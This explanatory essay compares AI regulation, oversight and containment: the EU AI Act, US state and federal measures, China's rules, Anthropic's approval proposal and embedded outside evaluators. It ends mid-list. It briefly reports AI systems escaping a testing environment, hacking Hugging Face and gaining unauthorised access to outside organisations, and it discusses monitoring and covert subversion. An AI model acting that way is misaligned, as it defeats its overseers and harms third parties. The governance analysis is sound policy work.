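# Whether Regulation Can Contain Advanced AI: Rules, Oversight and Containment Compared

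## What is to be governed, and what it would mean to contain it

Regulating artificial intelligence (AI) means making and enforcing binding rules on how people and organisations build, sell and use AI systems. The European Union enacted a general AI law in 2024, and California and New York have since adopted laws for the largest developers. Many writers hold that governments can regulate AI but cannot contain it. In their view, rules may change how companies behave, but AI will keep spreading and becoming more capable. Whether they are right depends on what "contain" means and what is to be contained, which people on both sides of the debate often don't specify.

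The debate also tends to treat regulation, oversight and containment as the same thing. Regulation sets binding rules for an activity, backed by a public authority. Oversight is the continuing observation and judgment of a developer or system, with or without the power to intervene. Containment means keeping a system, capability or technology within set bounds. A government can have any of these without the others. For example, a licensing office can regulate developers without ever visiting them, and an inspector can oversee a developer by reading every safety file but have no power to stop a launch.

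### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. The best-known ones are language models, which take in text and often images or sound, and produce text, computer code or commands to other software. Such a model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The weights are stored in very large files, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it, so much of the argument about containment is about who has a copy.

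Training sets the weights in two main stages, with no engineer writing them by hand. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the predictions better. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that the field's other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that this simple process produces. The second stage is largely reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, describes it as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.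 The developer then builds a product around the trained model, adding features such as a chat window, filters for harmful requests and web access.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written as a power of ten. A processor that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, and a hundred thousand of them running with no loss of efficiency would need about twelve days. Real pretraining runs take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with input from more than 100 experts.

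Legislators like to set thresholds by training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. But training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Some recent gains in capability also come from letting a model compute for longer when it is used, which training compute does not measure.

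### Inside the company, and out of it

A company can use a new model internally long before any customer sees it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They point out that the internal version may differ considerably from the public one. Companies often run "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and may let them read company code, write experimental code and launch training runs. AI research is one of the main uses of such models, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly working on their own successors.

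Outsiders see little of how AI companies deploy their models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) notes that these deployments face limited external oversight, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, acknowledges a significant information gap about how companies organise them.

The available evidence suggests that AI companies' internal models are a good deal stronger than their public ones. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's December 2026 chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. OpenAI's equivalent chart, published two weeks earlier, also includes an unreleased model from November. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, an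 unreleased "Model 2" scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, which the company had already released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that Anthropic may have held Model 2 back because it is highly specialised for internal tasks, because it is too dangerous to release, or because the company does not want to speed up its competitors.

Only a few companies are at the frontier of AI. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the research group Epoch AI names OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta as the best-resourced developers. It estimates that together they probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are close behind, mostly with models that anyone may download.

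That last difference matters more for containment than almost any other fact about a model. When a company offers a model as a service, the weights stay on servers the company controls, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. The company can keep records, refuse requests, cut off a customer, or fix a fault for everyone at once. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. It need not be fully "open source", since developers often keep the training code and data private. Users run the model on private hardware, where the developer can't monitor it, and a user with some skill can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues stress that such a release is irreversible. A hosting site can take down its copy, which deters casual users, but copies that others have already downloaded remain.

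Stealing a model would have much the same effect as releasing it openly, and the stolen models would be more capable than the openly released ones. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### Rules for use and rules for development

A government can regulate the use of AI in a field such as hiring, lending or medicine, and it can regulate the development of more capable models. Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, thinks much of the current debate obscures this distinction (*Regulating AI Development*, 2026). He accepts that regulating use is feasible and already under way, but objects that people treat "regulate AI" as one project and so give development rules credibility that only use rules deserve.

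Success with rules on the use of AI proves little about rules on its development. Suppose a law obliges employers to test their screening software for bias before they reject anyone with it. An employer has an address, keeps records and faces applicants who can complain, and the regulator does not need to know how the underlying model was developed. Each time an employer complies, applicants benefit, even if a neighbouring country has no such law. Now suppose the aim is that nobody should build a model able to design a dangerous pathogen. Full compliance by every developer in one country achieves little if a developer in another country builds the model anyway. Koonin gives further reasons for thinking that development rules cannot work across borders, as part of the wider argument that AI can be regulated but not contained.

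In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar distinction for a different purpose. He worries that regulators in downstream fields such as drug development will be too slow and hold up the benefits. He wants more regulation of AI itself, with compulsory outside testing of models above a compute threshold and a government power to block releases that pose unacceptable risks.

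This proposal also shows that the line between use and development is less clear than Koonin makes it. A power to block release applies only at the point of release, so it does not stop a company from training a model or using it internally. When a model writes code for its own successor, that is both use and development. Kwon and Casper argue that current laws follow the pattern of product regulation, in which duties begin when a product reaches the market, and that internal deployment happens before that point. Regulating use can also affect development, because a jurisdiction with a large market can make access conditional on how a company develops its models. But this gives only companies that want customers there a reason to comply.

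### A system, a capability, a technology

"Containing AI" can refer to at least three different things.

"Advanced AI" can refer to one running system, such as an AI agent with access to a company's servers. Containing it means limiting what it can reach and do: which files it can read, whether it can use the internet, and whether it can copy its own weights elsewhere. This is largely an engineering problem that a single developer can work on, and a government can require the work. It is hard partly because it is hard to tell where the system ends. Kwon and Casper think an internal research system that calls on other AI systems and changes the code they depend on is better understood as a node in a network than as a product with a boundary.

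Containment can also mean limiting who can obtain a capability, such as the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Securing a single machine is not enough for this, because a capability can reach new people when a hosted model's safeguards fail, when a developer releases the weights, when somebody steals them, or when another developer trains a model that can do the same. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes it cheaper to train such a model.

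Finally, it can refer to the technology as a whole: the published methods, the people who know them, the chips, and the growing use of AI in ordinary work. Containing AI in this sense would mean stopping or limiting its advance, or its spread through the economy, everywhere people pursue it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", and containment would have to cover all of them.

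Containing a single AI system does not contain the capability it has or the wider use of AI. A laboratory could seal its own system completely while a competitor trains an equally capable one. A government could keep the most dangerous hacking abilities from the public while millions of offices adopt AI for accounting. However, if a system copies its weights out of the laboratory, or an intruder does, the developer loses control of both the system and the capability.

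### Strong and weak containment

Containment can succeed in a strong or a weak sense. Strong containment means that nobody outside the permitted bounds develops or holds the capability in question. Weak containment means delaying or narrowing its spread without preventing it. Koonin writes that nuclear nonproliferation succeeded in "slowing but not preventing proliferation", which makes it a case of weak containment. The same terms can be extended to the other two objects.

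| Object | Strong containment | Weak containment |
|---|---|---|
| A running system | It never acts outside its permitted environment | It gets out less often, or does less when it does |
| A capability | Nobody outside the permitted group develops or holds it | Outsiders get it later, or fewer of them get it |
| The technology | Development or spread stops at a set limit everywhere | Both continue, more slowly or in fewer places |

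The distinction affects how to judge a rule with gaps. A single developer outside the rules is enough to defeat strong containment of a capability, but weak containment may lose only part of its value, depending on how quickly that developer can catch up and who gets access to the result. So the pathogen example above is less hopeless than it looks, if a delay is worth having.

Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight models on prominent benchmarks. If that gap is typical, a company that keeps its weights private can expect a comparable model to be free to download within a year. The estimate probably understates the companies' real lead a little, because it leaves out their unreleased models. A particular dangerous ability may also spread faster or slower than the benchmark gap suggests.

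The value of a month's delay also varies. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure that falls as a model gets better at predicting data it has not seen. Since early 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. The figures cover only one company's models, tested on one dataset drawn from that company's own code. But if progress elsewhere has sped up at all similarly, a follower six months behind in late 2026 is much further behind in ability than a follower six months behind was in 2024. The value of the delay also depends on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from a capability that others already hold. A six-month delay is more useful if software companies spend it repairing flaws in their software.

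The claim that AI can be regulated but not contained therefore covers several claims, some much harder to establish than others. Hardly anyone believes that rules for hiring software could achieve strong containment of the whole technology. It is far less clear whether control of chips, or compulsory security for model weights, could keep one dangerous capability away from most of the people who would misuse it, for two years or for ten. The question to examine is which kind of government action can achieve which kind of containment, of what, and for how long.

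## Regulation: rules for an activity that continues

Scholars often start from the American sociologist Philip Selznick's definition of regulation as sustained and focused control that a public agency exercises over activities a community values (*Focusing Organizational Research on Regulation*, 1985). This excludes a single court judgment, because the control has to continue, and a company's promise to itself, because a public agency has to exercise the control. The last part of the definition matters most for AI, because a community that values an activity wants it to continue. Governments forbid burglary, but they regulate banks, airlines and drug makers because people want loans, flights and medicines, and want them to do less damage.

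On Selznick's definition, the claim that "AI can be regulated but not contained" is partly about what "regulated" means, since an agency that regulates a valued activity normally assumes the activity will continue. Regulators can still ban particular things within that activity. Drug regulators keep some drugs off the market permanently while the trade in medicines continues. A government that values AI in general could likewise forbid a model able to design a pathogen.

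In *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (2002), the British legal scholar Julia Black defines regulation more broadly, as a sustained and focused attempt to change other people's behaviour according to defined standards or purposes, in order to produce a broadly identified outcome. The regulator need not be a state, and the outcome could be the end of the activity. An international ban on training larger models would count as regulation under Black's definition but fits Selznick's poorly. If Black's definition is right, containment is one possible aim of regulation, and whether regulation achieves it is an empirical question.

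### From disclosure to prohibition

Rules for AI differ in how much they let the developer decide. The mildest is a duty to disclose, which requires the company to publish its safety procedures or report accidents but otherwise leaves it free to act as it chooses. A conduct standard prescribes how the company must work, for instance by requiring it to test whether each model can help with weapons. Under liability, the company may release what it wants, but the courts make it pay for any harm that results. This gives it a reason to hold back a model that looks likely to cost more in damages than it earns.

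When rules require approval before release, a model stays off the market until an authority clears it. Licensing of development requires permission earlier, before training. Under a prohibition, developers cannot apply for permission at all. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, lists licensing regimes, temporary and permanent pauses, and controls on the inputs to AI among the field's proposals.

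A rule can contain AI when it limits which systems may exist or who may have them, and when someone can enforce that limit. A requirement to publish test results sets no such limit. If developers need approval before release and the regulator can refuse it, a refusal keeps a capability from the public until another developer offers the same thing or someone steals it. A licensing requirement for training goes further, because a model that is refused a licence is never built in that jurisdiction.

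The order of force is only a rough guide to this, though. A requirement to protect model weights from theft is only a conduct standard, yet it directly limits who can obtain a capability. An outright ban may leave every capability as available as before. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices the EU prohibits, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and, since December 2026, "nudification" apps, but a company may still train and sell a general model that somebody could adapt to read employees' emotions.

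### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts AI on the EU market, wherever it is based. Part of the Act sorts AI systems by use and places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026. In June, the EU's member states gave final approval to amendments that postponed them, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

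The new dates are December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date, was that the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards. By October 2026 they had published one. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding anyway, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and says that Brussels only gave itself more time.

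The postponement did not affect the rules for general-purpose models, which matter more for containment. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, describes the tiers in these rules. Developers of models trained with at least 10^23 operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model was trained with at least 10^25 operations, or the Commission's AI Office designates a smaller one, its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice provides the details. Signatories agree to outside evaluation unless the model closely resembles one already judged safe or they can't find suitable experts.

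The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would exceed €9 billion. The Commission can also demand documents and send in experts to examine a model.

The European Commission's strongest power is to "request" that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, according to the consolidated text on its *Article 93* page. This goes beyond disclosure and gives the EU a real means of limiting who can use a hosted model. But the power covers a model's place on the market, and developers don't have to wait for permission to train one. The Commission explains that they must notify it once they realise that a model in development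 will be among the most advanced. Recall would also do little about an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), tested the limits of the Act almost at once. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen, in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), considers this remark new in connection with specific incidents.

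According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In October the Commission disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questioned whether the Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. If it doesn't, the EU's most powerful remedy applies only after the testing stage, which is when these models escaped.

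### The American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have annual revenue of at least $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 operations. As of May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that only three models exceeded that compute threshold: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A covered developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to CSIS, it must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the law protects whistleblowers. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation.

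New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and fines them up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. During negotiations, the legislature removed whistleblower protections and a requirement to hire outside evaluators.

The Illinois legislature approved SB 315 in 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper's note *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), it is the only one of the three laws to require third-party audits. It otherwise resembles the other two, and its reporting times are the same as California's.

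No official can use these laws to stop a company from training or releasing a model. The California law comes closest, though indirectly, because a company breaks it by releasing a model that its own published framework commits it to withhold as too dangerous. But the company writes the framework and may revise it.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely and operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no shutdown provision in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. It also found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while those close to the companies' existing practice became law. The American laws passed so far are therefore poor evidence of what stricter regulation could do.

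### Washington

States have passed AI laws, while the federal government has issued orders. President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 creates a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatens to restrict some federal funding for states whose laws the administration deems onerous. It imposes no duties on developers. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress had earlier dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

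The June 2026 order came after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials with its ability to find software flaws. It sets up a voluntary arrangement under which companies give federal evaluators access to models before release, and a company that declines faces no penalty. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) adds that agencies must develop a classified process for identifying and assessing such models, and judges that the order went beyond any earlier federal intervention in the industry. As Koonin notes, the order says it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or clearance, and it is a reduced version of a draft the president withdrew.

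The June order gives nobody the power to block a release. Yet on 12 June, according to CSIS, the government used export controls to block access to Mythos and its sister model Fable for anyone who was not a US citizen. This contained a capability without needing an AI law. The directive covered only models whose weights were on a company's servers, where the company could still refuse users access, but it shows that a government's general powers may go much further than its AI rules.

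Congress has considered giving the power to block unsafe models a proper legal basis. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that combined this power with a duty of care for AI companies and an override of state AI laws. A milder House draft, which DLA Piper analysed in June, borrowed heavily from those state laws. It included civil penalties and a three-year expiry date on its main provisions.

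### China

China's central rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, come closer to requiring approval before release than any rules in Europe or the United States. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator. It must also use lawfully obtained training data and keep the model's output within the state's political limits. Officials can order corrections or suspend the service, and can impose fines under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

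In practice, a chatbot for the general public launches only after the regulator has accepted it. But the Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a model of any size and use it internally without this approval. These rules give China firm control over release but hardly any over training. That makes sense for a government that worries about what its citizens read and also wants its companies to catch up with American ones.

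### Approval on the model of aviation

Amodei's proposal of June 2026 is a harder case for the claim that regulation doesn't contain advanced AI, because it would let the government block a release. This power and the proposal's compulsory tests are modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. The government could also reverse a release it had allowed. Amodei limits the blocking power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

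The rules in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), for example, would cover a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The developer would have to test its models for the four risks and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, get access to the developer's most capable models and publish its own verdict.

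A government agency would then look for specific failures, such as missing documents, an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or a company that gave the evaluator too little time and access. It would also look for a finding that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company fixed the problems and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

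The framework is weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it, but the framework doesn't require the agency's consent before each release. Its suggested safeguards against overreach include a rule that the agency may act only through the courts and another that it may not rely on its own risk assessment. If a legislature adopted both, the agency would depend on the developer or the evaluator to find the danger, and then on a judge to act on it.

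Even so, it would be much stronger than OpenAI's proposal from eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator OpenAI proposed could not block deployment at all.

The Anthropic scheme would provide some weak containment of capabilities. The agency could keep a dangerous hosted model from most of the public or withdraw it after release, and the compulsory security programme would make theft harder. The scheme is poorly suited to open-weight models. Nobody can reverse their release, so the agency would have to act beforehand, but the scheme normally allows release first and investigates afterwards.

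Internal use before release is the larger gap. Anthropic's framework would require risk reports to cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones, but disclosure is the least forceful kind of rule. The framework uses "deployment" for use both inside and outside the company, so a legislature could write the blocking power to cover both, though Amodei's essay refers to blocking a model's release.

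The difference matters most for automated research. A model that can do the work of AI researchers is most valuable to the company that built it. Most of the danger the proposal describes would arise inside that company, while the model helps to build its successor, whether or not the model is ever released to the public. To limit that danger, an agency would need authority over internal deployment or training itself, through some form of licence. Amodei accepts that stronger measures may become necessary if AI systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, but does not want to legislate for that yet.

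### What regulators know, and whom the rules favour

Amodei raises the familiar objection that regulators lack the information to make such decisions well, which he links to the economist Friedrich Hayek. He adds the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic had met the problem in its own voluntary safety rules. Amodei writes that a company with a fixed list of requirements may well spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A company can rewrite its own rules much more easily than a legislature can. For this reason, Amodei supported little more than transparency in 2023 and 2024.

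Amodei now replies that the risks are clear enough to name, and the framework would have the agency review at least once a year who is covered. But Koonin thinks making release conditional on tests is unlikely to work, because the risks are so broad, people can use a model in so many ways, and the technology moves so fast. Koonin would rather give a government body continuing access to a developer's internal records and the power to demand fixes, much as bank examiners have.

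The objection seems to me stronger against some rules than others.

Judging whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen takes far more knowledge than checking whether a company guards its weights or has reported an accident. Part of the shortage is in the number of people. Christoph describes the EU unit for the riskiest models as small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller, and cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Governments can hire more people, but perhaps not fast enough to keep up with improvements in the models.

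Critics also object that such rules favour incumbents. Testing, audits and legal advice cost a large company a tiny share of its revenue but could bankrupt a small one. The large companies also help to write the rules. CSIS notes that largely the same few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, gave their views on all the frameworks it compared. A competitor may reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would gain from the compulsory tests it proposes for the industry.

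The usual reply to the concern about competition is that the thresholds spare newcomers. Under Anthropic's scheme, the rules don't apply to a start-up until it earns or spends hundreds of millions of dollars, and by then an evaluator's fee is small beside the cost of training. This answers the concern about competition fairly well, but the thresholds weaken containment. A developer with little revenue could train a dangerous model, publish the weights and never come under the rules. Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047. He said that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered, and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security.

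The EU lets the AI Office designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, which spares most small developers but still allows the Office to act against a dangerous exception. This approach works only if the Office learns of the model in time, which for an open-weight model means before the developer publishes it.

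## Oversight: observation, judgment and the power to intervene

Oversight consists of access to information about a developer or system, the competence to judge that information, and the power to act on the judgment. The AI Office may have the power to restrict a model but not learn of the model in time, which would be a failure of oversight. Some arrangements provide access and competence but no power to act.

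Each part of oversight is worth much less without the others. An overseer without access can judge only what the company chooses to publish. One with access but not competence receives the files but can't tell which pages matter. That may be worse than having no files, since the company can truthfully say that the regulator saw everything. Koonin warns that documentation duties that sound simple in a statute can become "compliance theater". An overseer who lacks only power may be right about a danger, but nothing changes unless the company agrees to act or public pressure forces it to.

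Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) contains a similar list. Apollo, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, expects outside evaluations to achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

### Watching a system and watching a company

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires "human oversight" of high-risk systems, meaning that a person supervises them while they are in use. The provider must design each system so that this person can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The supervisor should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. When software ranks job applicants, for example, a recruiter should be able to see that a ranking looks wrong and ignore it.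 The EU has postponed Article 14, so it won't apply before December 2027.

In institutional oversight, the overseer examines how the developer trains and tests its models, whether it notices when they misbehave, and whether it keeps its promises. An inspector at the developer's office might find that it skipped half its safety tests, which a recruiter using its software has no way to discover. But the inspector won't be there when the software ranks the applicants, so it is the recruiter who can reject a bad ranking.

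Supervising AI agents increasingly depends on inspecting the company that develops them. An agent can take thousands of actions in the time a person needs to review a few, so developers use other software to monitor agents and select what people should review. Someone then has to check that this software works and covers every agent. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that monitoring is getting more difficult with frontier models. Anthropic has begun to publish measures of how well it oversees its own agents, which at least lets outsiders follow the trend. But the company chooses what to measure and takes the measurements itself, so only someone with inside access could confirm them.

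### The bank examiner's position

Banking distinguishes regulation, the rules that apply to every bank, such as minimum capital, from supervision, the continuing examination of individual banks. At the largest American banks, examiners from public agencies often work on the premises. They read confidential loan files and internal risk reports, question staff, and tell managers what to change. Examiners can demand changes even when a bank satisfies every written rule, if they think it is taking foolish risks. If the managers refuse, the agency can issue formal orders and fines, and the bank can eventually lose its charter, the licence it needs to operate.

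Koonin prefers this approach to tests before release. One advantage is that a supervisor can respond to a risk nobody foresaw when the legislature wrote the rules.

Supervisors can have all three parts of oversight and still fail. The Federal Reserve reviewed its own handling of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, and found that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and hadn't done enough to make the bank fix those they identified. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed.

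Koonin's main reservation is that supervision works because banks are "jurisdictionally captive". They need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, all of which a government can withdraw. Koonin argues that an AI laboratory, which needs none of these, could relocate, distribute its work or publish its weights if it found supervision intolerable.

The largest developers' threat to relocate is not very convincing. They train models in enormous data centres they can't move, and American export law limits where the best chips may go. They also need American customers and investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock-market listing set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A company that needs this much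 capital can't easily leave the country that supplies most of it. Moving also wouldn't free it from the EU's rules, which apply to any company that sells there.

Publishing the weights is a more serious threat, because it is quick and no government can undo it. But the company would be giving away the product it sells, and its managers would still be subject to the courts. The threat is more credible from a developer that earns little from its models or already gives them away. A government could also make developers depend on its permission to operate, as banks already do. Bank charters were created by law, and a licence to use very large amounts of computing power could give supervisors similar power over developers.

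Koonin's other point, that a domestic supervisor has no jurisdiction over developers abroad, is harder to answer. Koonin therefore supports supervision for the visibility and accountability it brings within one country, and objects only when advocates present it as a way to constrain AI development worldwide.

### Evaluators inside the company

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) also uses the bank examiner as a model. The September essay proposes that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei considers this access the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic immediately committed to providing it and called on governments to require it of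 other companies.

One reason for putting evaluators inside AI companies is that outside testers often received a model shortly before its release, which was too late. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs a model, and testing the model alone can't reveal them.

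Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun receiving this access. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the material would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see that material and publish their reasoned conclusions. They need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that METR's six-member team has company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions.

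METR's reports of 5 November show how much outside researchers have learned from such access so far. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) recounts how METR's researchers studied, over 11 weeks from August to October, whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They examined internal data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Even so, nobody could have produced such an estimate from public information alone.

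However, Lorica notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Competence also limited the assessment, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain about it.

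METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This is good evidence that the evaluators felt free to disagree in public, but they had no power to make Anthropic act on their findings.

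Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, then asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted material could help other AI developers move faster. White (2026) accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the report, but not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Bank examiners already work on that basis, since the law entitles them to see commercial secrets and requires them to keep them confidential.

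OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Amodei's essay on 12 September by pledging the same kind of access, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months to test specific claims, for instance that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers.

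OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction could matter a good deal, because employees are often the first to know that a written safety procedure isn't being followed. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report that and explain how it limits its conclusions.

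### The White House Accord

The closest thing to a common American standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment. They should also ensure that models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
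2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company remedies any faults.

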